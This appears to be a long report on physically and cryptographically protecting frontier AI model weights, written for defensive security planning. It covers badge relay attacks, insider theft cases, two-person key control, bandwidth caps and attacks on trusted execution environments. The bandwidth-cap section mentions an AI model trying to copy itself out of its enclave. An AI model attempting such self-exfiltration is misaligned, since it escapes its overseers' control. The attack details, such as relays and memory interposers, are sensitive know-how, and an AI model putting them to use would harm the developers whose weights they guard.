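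The controller is usually on the organisation's computer network, so flaws in its software can let an attacker in without a badge. *Hands-Free Lockpicking*, by Stockenreitner and Schober, describes critical flaws in exos 9300, a door system that dormakaba sells mainly to large European companies. Their advisory on the controllers, *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in dormakaba Access Manager*, warns that attackers could unlock any door and change the controllers' settings without logging in. *Dormakaba flaws allow to access major organizations' doors* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the flaws affected several thousand customers, including some high-security sites. A company that protects its weights from network attacks therefore has to protect its door system too.

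### Relay attacks

A relay attack can open a door without breaking the badge's cryptography. One attacker stands near an employee in a café with a device that acts as a reader, while an accomplice at the data centre door holds a device that acts as a badge. The devices pass the door's challenge to the employee's badge and send back the badge's genuine answer, so the door opens.

The only physical evidence of a relay is the extra delay. Radio waves travel about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so each nanosecond of round-trip time corresponds to about 15 cm of separation. A relay over 30 m adds at least 60 m of travel, or 200 nanoseconds, plus any delay from the attackers' electronics.

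Contactless card standards allow far longer delays because a card may need time to compute. ISO 14443, which covers both MIFARE and DESFire, sets a default wait for a reply of about 4.8 milliseconds, roughly 24,000 times the radio delay of the 30 m relay. A card can request a wait of up to about 4.9 seconds.

The standard is stricter when a card first makes contact, when it must reply in 86 to 91 microseconds. Přeučil and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment that got around this limit. A fake card used a copied serial number to complete the first exchange itself, then relayed the rest over Bluetooth. It also changed the message that tells the reader how long to wait.

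### Measuring the distance to a badge

Distance bounding is the standard defence. The reader measures the round trip and calculates the farthest away the card can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × (measured time − card's processing time) ÷ 2

Suppose the measured time is 1,000 nanoseconds and the card is known to take 900 to process the signal. The signal's round trip then took 100 nanoseconds, so the card is at most 15 m away. But if the processing time can vary by 100 nanoseconds, the reader can't distinguish a card at the door from one 15 m away. Good protocols therefore do their slow cryptography before or after the timed part and keep the timed replies as simple as possible.

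In an early design by Stefan Brands and David Chaum, the reader sends one random bit at a time. The card combines each bit with a secret bit and replies immediately. A distant attacker who waits for the real card's answer will be late, and one who guesses has a 50 percent chance of being right each time. Over 20 rounds, the chance of guessing every bit is about one in a million.

DESFire cards from EV2 onwards have a related feature called Proximity Check. The reader and card each generate eight random bytes and swap them quickly while the reader times the exchange. They then use a shared key to confirm that nobody altered the bytes.

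Přeučil and colleagues describe two ways around the check, one of which works when several cards share its key. Because the check runs only once, before the reader asks for any data, an attacker can pass it with a card at the door and then relay the rest of the exchange to a different card far away. Giving each card its own key makes this much harder.

The second method speeds up the card, which takes its timing from the reader's radio signal, normally at 13.56 MHz. Daniel Celiano found that a DESFire EV2 still worked at 16.3 MHz, about 20 percent faster, and calculated that the time saved would allow a relay over at least 40 km. For example, a reply that normally takes 1.6 milliseconds would finish about 0.27 milliseconds early, enough time for a radio signal to travel 40 km and back. Celiano didn't demonstrate an attack at that distance, but the calculation shows why a limit measured in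 milliseconds can't establish that a badge is at the door.

A PIN pad is a cheaper precaution. The relay supplies the badge's responses but not the PIN, so the accomplice at the door must also have seen or guessed the PIN.

### Red Zones in the draft SL5 Standard

Tailgating requires no electronics. An employee badges in, and someone carrying a heavy box follows before the door closes. The badge reader has worked correctly, but it can't count how many people went through.

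The draft SL5 Standard addresses this through the building's construction. Thiergart and colleagues base their Red Zones on ICD 705, a US intelligence directive for rooms where staff handle the most sensitive intelligence. They adopt only some of its rules, and which ones they adopt depends on whether the company wants to prevent only the theft of weights and keys or also sabotage and the theft of research.

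| Requirement | What it adds to a badge |
|---|---|
| Walls, floor and ceiling that form a complete barrier | An intruder can't avoid the door by going through a ceiling space or under a raised floor |
| A vestibule with two interlocking doors at every entry and exit | The second door stays shut until the system has checked the person inside |
| Sensors that detect tailgating | One valid entry admits one person |
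| Several authentication factors | A stolen, copied or relayed badge is not enough |
| Sensors at the perimeter and motion detectors inside | The system can detect someone who got in without using a badge |
| Alarm response within 5 or 15 minutes | An undisturbed intruder has limited time |

The response time is 15 minutes if staff lock all protected material in approved containers when the room is empty, and 5 minutes if the material stays accessible. Servers have to keep running when nobody is there, so the 5-minute limit seems more likely to apply, but Thiergart and colleagues don't specify whether a locked rack would count as a container.

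An intruder who copied data at one gigabyte a second could take 300 gigabytes in five minutes or 900 in fifteen, both less than a frontier model of several terabytes. But the intruder could also pull storage drives out of the rack and leave with them. The time limit therefore protects the weights much better if the drives are encrypted and the key is kept somewhere else.

Only staff with the highest of the draft's five clearance levels may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Vendors repairing equipment need a continuous escort. Here the badge is one part of a procedure that also includes vetting, a guard or escort, and a record of what the visitor did.

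Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager decides whether the room's construction is good enough, whereas a government official decides this for government facilities under ICD 705. This is a weakness, because a manager under pressure to open a data centre on time has a reason to be lenient. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

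### Contactless badges and the ban on wireless devices

The draft requires all equipment inside a Red Zone to be wired and permits no wireless devices. Read literally, this rule would bar contactless badges and readers from the zone because they communicate by radio, but the draft's rules for vestibules don't specify what kind of credential people should use.

The ban appears among the measures against leaking radio signals, so it may be aimed at phones, headsets and Wi-Fi equipment. An ordinary badge has no battery and responds only within a few centimetres of a reader, so a company could reasonably ask for an exemption. It would then have to make sure that each badge was ordinary, since a device with a battery, memory and a longer-range transmitter could be made to look like one.

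The company could instead keep radio outside the zone. Staff would use a contactless badge at the outer door and leave it in a locker before entering. Exits and doors within the zone would need another method, such as a PIN and a fingerprint. A smart card that staff insert into a slot would avoid radio and still answer a cryptographic challenge. It would be slower and its contacts would wear out, but it would defeat a relay attack that depends on reading a badge through someone's pocket.

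The zone's radio shielding would also make relay attacks on an inner door difficult, because the attackers' signal would have to get through the shield. It would not protect a reader on the outside of the first door.

### What data centre operators say they do

The large cloud companies publish general accounts of their physical security. Google lists biometric identification, metal detectors, cameras, vehicle barriers and laser-based intrusion detection. Amazon says staff must request access for a particular purpose and a limited time, and must use multifactor authentication. Doors to its server rooms sound an alarm if someone forces them or holds them open. Microsoft describes biometric checks and full-body metal screening on the way into and out of the data centre floor. The screening could catch a person leaving with a drive.

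These measures resemble parts of the draft SL5 Standard, but the companies wrote their accounts for cloud customers in general. In them, they don't say which buildings hold frontier weights, which badges the doors accept or whether the cables behind the readers use encryption. Outside auditors check many of the controls, but those audits are designed for ordinary business customers and don't test whether the controls would stop a state with a billion dollars. OpenAI recommended in 2024 that AI data centres control access strictly, monitor it around the clock and ban people from carrying data-storage devices in or out, but it was not describing its own sites.

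Official guidance doesn't yet fill the gap. NIST's July 2026 draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), covers the computing environment but leaves the site perimeter, building and staff to a related initiative. A gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, finds that current data centre standards rarely call for enough protection against leaking signals, except at classified sites. It recommends starting from a proven set of rules and adding what AI needs, much as the draft SL5 Standard does.

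RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites that only run finished models. RAND believes companies could build them now with proven technology. It acknowledges that restricted physical access, limited connectivity and fixed software would make the sites unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Training sites are harder to close off because technicians regularly have to replace failed parts among thousands of chips.

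### Shared buildings

AI developers often don't control entry to the facilities they use. Many rent chips from cloud companies, which may rent space in a colocation site, a building where several customers keep their own equipment. The building's owner issues the badges for the entrance, and each customer typically has a locked cage or room inside.

At a shared site, a valid badge at the front door is much weaker evidence that someone should have access to the weights, because other customers' employees, their contractors and the owner's technicians all have good reasons to be in the building. An attacker could rent a small amount of space and receive a genuine badge. The security of the weights then depends on the inner door and on whether the cage is closed above and below as well as on the sides.

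A large tenant can install its own controls. Google says that in other companies' data centres it adds biometric systems, cameras and metal detectors independent of the building owner's. A smaller tenant may have to accept the owner's badge system, including its old cards and cables, and might not be able to tell whether someone has changed the controller's settings.

A wire cage wouldn't meet the draft SL5 Standard, which requires a continuous barrier and radio shielding. A tenant might build a complete Red Zone inside a shared building, but Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building. They also have not decided how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that Red Zones share. If a Weight Enclave needs its own building, companies that now rent space will need years to move, so they have to know well before 2028.

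## What if the person holding a valid credential is the thief?

A badge system can stop an outsider with a copied card, but it lets in an employee whose own card is valid. Prosecutors in San Francisco have brought two cases against engineers at AI companies who had legitimate jobs and working credentials. One ended in a conviction, and the other has not yet gone to trial.

### Linwei Ding at Google

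Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the chips in its AI data centres. His job gave him authorised access to confidential files about the chips, the software that manages them and the models they run. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleges that he copied such files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023. Google monitored certain data transfers, so he allegedly pasted the material into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. The trade secrets in the original charges were chip designs and data centre software, not model weights.

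Google required two-factor login for work accounts and badges at its front entrances. Neither could have stopped Ding, because his login and badge were valid.

Prosecutors also allege that a colleague used Ding's badge to hide his absence. In December 2023, Google's investigators reviewed footage from the entrance to his building and saw another employee scan the badge on days when Ding was in China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). If the allegation is true, a genuine badge was used to create a false record of Ding's presence.

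Google had caught Ding uploading more files earlier that month. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted his copies. About three weeks later, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up, Google found the older uploads, the first of which was by then 19 months old.

A federal jury convicted him in January 2026, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV. The verdict doesn't settle what happened with the badge, because the scanning was not one of the charges.

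### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of hiding the recording device in OpenAI's conference room, is a Saudi national who had worked at the company since July 2025. Prosecutors allege that he planted it around 28 September 2026, two days before staff found it. He had no authority to enter the room or join its meetings, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

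The employee arrested after a listening device was found in an OpenAI conference room faces one charge, intercepting oral communications, and has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication of improper access to weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) describes a later court filing, dated 23 November, in which prosecutors wrote that the engineer's computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI, and that his phone held a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement, which didn't cover conversations.

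The next day a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" at present, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Prosecutors had told the court they knew of no evidence of espionage, though at the hearing they said they had found trade-secret material on his computer. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove unfounded. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

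### Requiring a second person

Dual authorization is the usual defence against an insider who acts alone. It works best for a well-defined operation that a company can lock, such as decrypting a weight file. It would have done much less to prevent Ding's uploads or a hidden microphone, because a company can't require two approvals each time an engineer opens a document or walks past a meeting room.

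Thiergart and colleagues require two people for operations on protected weights, at least one of whom must be a custodian with the highest clearance. A company can enforce this rule through an approval system or by splitting the key.

In an approval system, software holds a request until a second person approves it. This is easy to set up and change, but the whole key still exists on some machine. An administrator who controls that machine or the approval software may be able to bypass the second approval.

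Splitting the key removes this shortcut, because no single person or machine holds enough of it to use. Cutting the key in half is a poor way to split it. Someone who holds half of a 128-bit key has only 64 bits left to guess, which a well-funded attacker can do. The company would also lose the key if either half went missing.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method, threshold secret sharing, in which any chosen number of shares recovers the secret and a smaller number reveals nothing. It relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line but one point does not. Suppose a company wants any two of three custodians to be able to recover the secret number 5. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 17:

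1. The company picks a random number from 0 to 16, say 3, and forms the line f(x) = 5 + 3x. The secret is the value of the line at x = 0.
2. It gives the custodians the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. It then destroys the secret and the random number.
3. The first and third custodians later combine their shares. The line rises by 14 − 8 = 6 over two steps, or 3 per step. One step back from 8 is 5, the secret.

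Software does the last step with a formula that works for any two shares y₁ and y₂ at positions x₁ and x₂:

secret = (x₂ × y₁ − x₁ × y₂) ÷ (x₂ − x₁) = (3 × 8 − 1 × 14) ÷ 2 = 5

The first custodian can't work out the secret from the 8 alone. If the secret were 0, the random number would have to be 8. If it were 12, the random number would have to be 13, because 12 + 13 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one random number, and all of those numbers were equally likely, so the custodian can't rule any secret out. Without the remainders, the custodian would have learned that the secret was at most 8, because a line that never falls and reaches 8 at x = 1 can't have started above 8.

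A custodian acting alone can't work out the key, no matter how much computing power they have. The method therefore still works even if the discoveries behind the NSA's December warning turn out to break the signatures in security keys. For a real 256-bit key, the company uses a prime larger than any possible key. To require three people instead of two, it replaces the line with a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

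Having more shares than the threshold protects against loss and absence. It also increases the number of pairs who could conspire. If each custodian has an 80 percent chance of being reachable in an emergency, independently of the others, the trade-off looks like this:

| Shares needed | Chance of reaching enough custodians | Pairs who could recover the key |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 64% | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 90% | 3 |
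| 2 of 5 | 99% | 10 |

A single dishonest custodian can still make a decryption attempt fail. If the third custodian submits 10 instead of 14, the formula gives 7 and the decryption fails. The basic method doesn't reveal who lied, but more elaborate versions let the custodians check one another's shares.

The more serious weakness is key recovery, because some machine has to combine the shares, and anyone who controls that machine can copy the complete key and use it without the custodians from then on.

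### Using a hardware security module

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that addresses this by combining the shares internally and using keys without releasing them. Many HSMs let a company store the shares of a master key on smart cards, so several cardholders must be present to load or restore the key.

For everyday operations, an HSM can instead keep its master key whole and follow a quorum rule, such as any two of 50 registered custodians. The custodians then need no shares, only credentials that can sign. Loading an encrypted model onto a group of servers might go as follows:

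1. An engineer submits a request that names the weight file, the servers and the time.
2. Two custodians review it, and each signs it with their own hardware credential.
3. The HSM checks that both signatures are valid and come from different people.
4. The HSM uses its master key to decrypt a second key, which encrypts only this weight file, and sends that second key to the servers.
5. The servers decrypt the weights and start the model.

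Companies use two layers of keys because a hardware security module (HSM) is far too slow to decrypt terabytes of weights itself. A dishonest engineer who obtains the second key gets only one model. Custodians who approve requests without reading them add little protection, and the administrator of the quorum list must not be able to add custodians alone.

After step 5 the quorum has no further control over the weights. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that sensitive data has to be unencrypted during computation, and this includes the weights while the model runs. If a model runs for a month after two people approve it once, an administrator with enough access to the servers could copy the weights during that month without anyone else's approval. The company can reduce this risk by releasing the second key only to chips that prove they are running approved software.

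### How much a second approval helps

Suppose 50 custodians can decrypt a company's weights, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The figure is an assumption, since nobody publishes a measured rate. The chance that at least one is corrupt is:

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

If every decryption needs two people, a theft needs at least two corrupt custodians. To get that probability, subtract the chance of exactly one as well:

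1 − 0.995⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.005 × 0.995⁴⁹ ≈ 2.6%

The same calculation works for other numbers of people:

| Approvals needed | Chance of enough corrupt custodians among 50 | Among 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 22% | 4.9% |
| Two | 2.6% | 0.11% |
| Three | 0.21% | 0.0015% |

On these assumptions, requiring a second approval reduces the risk more than cutting the number of custodians from 50 to 10. Doing both reduces it about 200-fold. RAND's experts disagree over whether companies must cut access to the low tens of people, but a company that can't get below 50 could still gain a lot from requiring a second approval.

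The two corrupt custodians also have to be paired on the same request. If custodians can choose who approves their requests, a corrupt one will choose an accomplice. If the system picks the approver at random from the other 49, it will pick the accomplice only about 2 percent of the time, and each honest custodian who receives a strange request may report it. NIST's catalogue similarly recommends rotating approval duties to make collusion harder.

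### When a state does the recruiting

These calculations assume that custodians become corrupt independently of one another. But a state that wants the weights will know that it needs two custodians and will try to recruit that many.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a state mounts a recruitment campaign against the company, and that each custodian then has a 5 percent chance of giving in. Without a campaign, nobody is corrupt. Any given custodian still has a 0.5 percent chance of being corrupt, as before, but the risk is now concentrated in one scenario:

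| | At least one corrupt | At least two corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Independent custodians | 22% | 2.6% |
| One recruitment campaign | 9.2% | 7.2% |

A second approval removes almost nine-tenths of the risk if custodians are compromised independently, but only about a fifth if a single campaign targets them, because a campaign that succeeds with one custodian will usually succeed with another. A company that tested its custodians one at a time would get the same results in both cases.

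States have allegedly recruited more than one insider at the same company. The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged* announced charges over a plot to give Saudi officials private information about Twitter users. A jury found one of the former employees guilty in 2022, and the other left the country before prosecutors could charge him, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. The case shows why a company shouldn't estimate the risk of a compromised quorum by multiplying together the small probabilities that each member is recruited, since one state may recruit several of them. It doesn't show that recruited insiders can defeat a quorum, because Twitter's user data wasn't behind one.

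The second person may not need to be corrupt. The colleague who allegedly scanned Ding's badge might have thought it was a harmless favour. A custodian who is busy or trusts a friend can also approve a theft without realising it.

### Vetting under the draft SL5 Standard

The draft SL5 Standard tries to reduce the number of corrupt custodians as well as the harm each can do. Thiergart and colleagues assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access it gives to protected models and critical systems. The checks and obligations accumulate:

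| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background disclosure form, basic checks and a confidentiality agreement |
| SenL-3 | A duty to report foreign contacts, and restrictions on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and referees, notice of travel, and a signed acknowledgment of the dual authorization rules |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for weight custodians, and restrictions after they leave the company |

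The company repeats its screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. It also monitors staff more intensively at each higher level.

Several of these rules rely on honest answers. SenL-3 would have required Ding to disclose his work for Chinese companies, but he had already signed an agreement with Google restricting outside work, and he allegedly told the company nothing. Theft can also happen between screenings, even on the strictest schedule, since Ding's main series of uploads lasted a little under a year.

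The disclosure form is modeled on the SF-86, which the US government uses for security clearances. A government can check the answers against intelligence and law enforcement records, but a company can use only sources that private employers may lawfully consult. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and suggest that the government could help through classified contracts, shared information or a new law. They haven't settled how to screen foreign nationals to an equivalent standard, which matters because the industry recruits worldwide.

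They present dual authorization as a way to partly compensate for weak vetting. It works well against a single employee who turns dishonest. It is less reliable against a foreign intelligence service, because the recruits whom private vetting is most likely to miss are also the most likely to work in pairs.

Dual authorization controls who can use a key, but the two people may be in separate offices. The draft's rule that two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone addresses physical theft, because the second person can see a technician remove a drive. But that person needs to understand the work well enough to tell a routine repair from a copying operation.

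### A limit on outgoing data

If two custodians conspire, or someone copies the weights from running servers, the copy still has to leave the building. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware on the boundary of each Weight Enclave to cap how fast data can flow out. The cap would work without anyone detecting the theft or identifying the thief, so it would also slow an AI model that tried to copy itself out, which the draft treats as a form of insider threat.

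The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the rate. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so at 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s) it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The draft doesn't set a rate, and the right one depends on the size of the model:

| Data leaving the enclave | At 1 Mbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 1,000 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB of weights | 93 days | 9 days | 2.2 hours |
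| The same weights, compressed to a quarter | 23 days | 2.3 days | 33 minutes |
| 1 GB of design documents | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 8 seconds |

The second row matters because a thief can store each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, usually with some loss of quality. A company should therefore base its limit on the size of the smallest version still worth stealing.

A thief who used the whole 1 Mbit/s connection would block its normal traffic, and somebody would notice. One who used a tenth of it would need about two and a half years to remove an uncompressed terabyte, by which time the model might have lost much of its value. The limit protects research secrets much less. Ding could probably have removed his files from such an enclave in an afternoon.

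The cap has to leave room for the model's legitimate output. At about four bytes per token, 1 Mbit/s carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second. If a company runs 10,000 AI agents that each send 50 tokens a second out of the enclave, it needs 16 Mbit/s. At that cap, a thief could take a terabyte in under six days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the results. They admit the method requires weights to be much larger than the output the company needs. It suits a laboratory that uses its models for its own research better than a service with millions of customers.

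Larger transfers have to go on encrypted physical drives. This again gives the custodians control over the fastest way to take data out, since two of them could approve both a drive and the key that opens it.

### What the rules cost researchers

Researchers often work by changing a line of code, running it and looking at the result. The draft prohibits this inside Weight Enclaves, where all code must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs. A researcher whose runs take five minutes can try nearly a hundred changes in an eight-hour day, but only seven if testing and signing add an hour to each.

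The draft lets staff and AI models experiment more freely on the wider SL5 network, outside the enclaves. This helps people whose work doesn't touch a protected model's weights, but not researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how a model works internally and have to read its weights. Some work meant to make models safer would therefore be among the most heavily delayed.

The draft may make it impossible to train a model across several sites. The sites in such a run normally exchange updates to the weights over a fast network, and an update can be about as large as the model. Under the draft, each enclave must fit in one facility, enclaves can't connect directly to each other, and anything over the outbound limit has to be carried out on a drive. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could train separately and exchange updates by physical delivery once a day. They list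 the problem as an open question and say evidence could change the requirement, for instance if someone showed that encrypted long-distance links can withstand attacks by a state.

Two-person rules also slow repairs. NIST's catalogue tells organisations to consider the danger of waiting for a second approval when they need to respond immediately. A company can keep more custodians on call, but it must then vet and pay more people, and anyone trying to recruit an insider has more targets.

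Some OpenAI employees have raised security concerns with management and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to five people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters story on NDTV. Some thought management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

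One complaint concerned the shared repository that holds most of OpenAI's code, where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. That makes collaboration easy, but it also means that one dishonest employee or stolen account can expose a great deal. Hacktron AI, a security company, said its researchers reached the repository in July after breaking into employees' ChatGPT accounts.

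OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain model weights. It also said it had acted to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

Both accounts could be accurate. The critics are anonymous, and OpenAI says it has changed some of the practices they complained about. But the company's assurance about weights doesn't address a complaint about research. One of Reuters' sources said that in August the executive in charge of product development moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, which suggests that management may have since accepted a slower pace.

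## Can chips or weights refuse to work without permission?

A weight file is a list of numbers, so it can't restrict who uses it. A developer can at best encrypt the file and control which machines receive the decryption key. A chip designer, however, can add circuits that stop the chip from computing without a valid licence. Companies already sell products that control the release of keys, but AI chips that require a licence are mostly proposals.

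### Giving the key only to an approved machine

When two custodians approve the decryption of a model, they are trusting the servers that will receive the key. Those servers must decrypt the weights to run the model because, as Anthropic explains, computing on encrypted data is not yet practical at the scale and speed AI services need. Developers can try to limit decryption to a trusted execution environment (TEE), the hardware-isolated area used in confidential computing. The processor encrypts the area's memory and blocks the operating system from accessing it.

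Device attestation lets the developer check the machine before sending the key. A typical exchange has six steps:

| Step | What happens | What the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Store | The developer encrypts the weights and puts the key in a key server | The key server and the people who run it |
| 2. Measure | As the machine starts, its hardware hashes each piece of software before running it | The small part of the hardware that runs first |
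| 3. Sign | The key server sends a new challenge, and the processor signs it together with the hashes | That nobody has extracted the processor's attestation key |
| 4. Check | The key server checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificate and the hashes | The manufacturer, and whoever approved the software |
| 5. Release | The key server encrypts the weight key so that only this TEE can read it | That the connection really ends inside the TEE that signed |
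| 6. Run | The TEE decrypts the weights and runs the model | The processor's isolation, and anyone who can touch the machine |

Step 4 establishes only that the machine is running the approved software. If that software has a flaw that leaks weights, the attestation will still be valid.

Large models run mostly on AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), rather than on a server's general-purpose processor (the CPU), so the protected area has to include the accelerator. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a setup in which the GPU sets aside part of its memory behind hardware barriers that keep out the operating system and the cloud company's administrators, and the CPU encrypts the weights before sending them there.

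Products of this kind are on sale. In *The On-Premises AI Dilemma*, Jaiswal (2026) promotes one from the security company Fortanix, for developers who want to run a model in a customer's data centre without giving the customer readable weights. Anthropic has published a paper, written with the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), on a similar system that it calls confidential inference. Anthropic describes the system as one component of its effort to secure its weights.

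### What current accelerators lack

The draft SL5 Standard calls for accelerators that protect weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the server. Such an accelerator would control access to its own memory, encrypt its links to other accelerators, and resist tampering with the parts where data is unencrypted. Thiergart and colleagues find that current products do not meet these requirements.

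Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the CPU's trusted execution environment (TEE) to isolate memory and verify code, so an attacker who breaks the CPU's protection may not need to break the GPU's. Current accelerators also can't prevent a composition attack, in which someone combines several permitted operations to do something forbidden. For example, one approved program might copy part of the memory for a backup, and another might send out files for debugging. Together, these individually harmless operations could leak the weights.

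Thiergart and colleagues point to two possible remedies. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, removes the need to trust the CPU and attests to the order in which the accelerator performs its tasks. Alternatively, a company could merge its operations into a few larger programs and verify that no combination of those programs leaks data. This doesn't require the chipmaker's help, but it makes the software harder to write.

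Scale has been another limit. Training a frontier model takes thousands of servers, but Petrie and Aarne reported in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (April 2025) that Nvidia's early version of confidential computing worked only within a single server.

The omission of physical attacks from vendors' threat models, which the draft also criticises, became more pressing in the autumn of 2025.

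### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

A server keeps most of its data in memory modules that plug into the motherboard, and the CPU encrypts a TEE's data before sending it there. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the CPU and the memory.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, used in newer servers |
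| Protection broken | Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP | Intel's SGX | Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP |
| Equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Access needed | Brief access to the motherboard | Access to the memory | Access to the memory, and control of the operating system's core |
| Result | Reading and changing protected memory | Forged attestations | Forged attestations and stolen secrets |

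Battering RAM manipulates signals so that an attacker can reach protected memory through an address that should lead elsewhere. In 2024 the same team published a cheaper attack on AMD, using equipment that SecurityWeek prices at $10, and the chipmakers fixed it in software. KU Leuven, the Belgian university that led the work, says the new weakness is in the hardware design and can't easily be fixed. It also says that the attack leaves no trace and that data centre maintenance staff are among the people who could carry it out.

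WireTap only reads data passing between the processor and memory. In under 45 minutes, it obtained a key that could be used to forge attestations, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

The WireTap researchers extended their attack to newer machines in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), exploiting a compromise in how servers encrypt memory. Earlier Intel chips for personal computers could protect up to 512 MB with stronger encryption. To protect up to a terabyte, Intel adopted a simpler method that produces the same encrypted value whenever the same data is stored at the same address. An observer can therefore notice when a value repeats without decrypting the memory, and can build a dictionary of encrypted values whose meaning is known.

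This was enough to extract an Intel attestation key from a single signature. The processor looks up values in a table while signing, and the lookups reveal the one-time random number used in the signature. As with the cloned YubiKeys, anyone who learns that number can compute the private key.

Earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes, though the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel, the core that controls the hardware.

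Chuang and colleagues also defeated Nvidia's protection without compromising a GPU. After forging the CPU's attestation, they presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them pass the checks while running programs without protection. Thiergart and colleagues object to this kind of dependence on the CPU.

The chipmakers don't dispute the results. In response to the September attacks, Intel said its memory encryption was never meant to stop someone with physical access and that it did not plan to issue a formal vulnerability notice (a CVE). It recommended an integrity mode, available on its newer server processors, as extra protection against Battering RAM. This mode detects altered data, so it is unlikely to stop an attacker who only reads. Intel kept the same position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD also treats physical attacks as out of scope and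 plans no fix, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it can't repair the encryption in existing processors with an update.

RAND introduces confidential computing at SL4, the level meant to defend against state operations, but even the amateur attacker in SL1 could afford the equipment for any of these attacks. An amateur would lack the skill and access to carry them out, but a bribed technician with access might not need the skill if someone else built the device.

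### Which machines the key server should accept

Stealing an attestation key can do more damage than compromising one server. An attacker could buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and forge a statement that the server is running approved software. If the developer's key server accepts any genuine processor of the right type, it would send the attacker the key that decrypts the model weights.

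A company can prevent this by accepting only processors on a list of machines it controls, a remedy mentioned by both Intel and Chuang and colleagues. An attacker would then have to tamper with a listed machine, which the company should be keeping inside its own facilities. The two-person rule for Red Zones also makes it harder for a technician to fit an interposer unnoticed.

A list doesn't help when the machine belongs to someone the developer doesn't trust. Fortanix promises that developer and customer can both benefit "without trusting each other", but the customer's staff have physical access to the server for as long as they need. On current hardware, Fortanix is promising more than the chipmakers do. The developer could add cameras, seals or inspections, but it would then be relying on more than the chip.

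Attested release still makes remote theft harder. An intruder who takes over the operating system through the network can't normally read the TEE's memory, and an encrypted file copied from storage is useless without its key.

### A chip that stops without a licence

Licensing controls the chip instead of the file. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes to put thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, in every AI accelerator. Each block would work as follows:

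1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and sends it through the chip's owner to whoever issues licences.
2. If the issuer agrees, it signs the nonce with its private key. The signature is the licence.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
5. Every operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops.

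The chip challenges the authority to prove its identity. The authority could be a national regulator or a group of countries, but Petrie's paper does not say which it should be.

A block has to control something the chip can't work without. It might determine whether a packet of data goes left or right. If enough blocks stop, the chip's results become useless.

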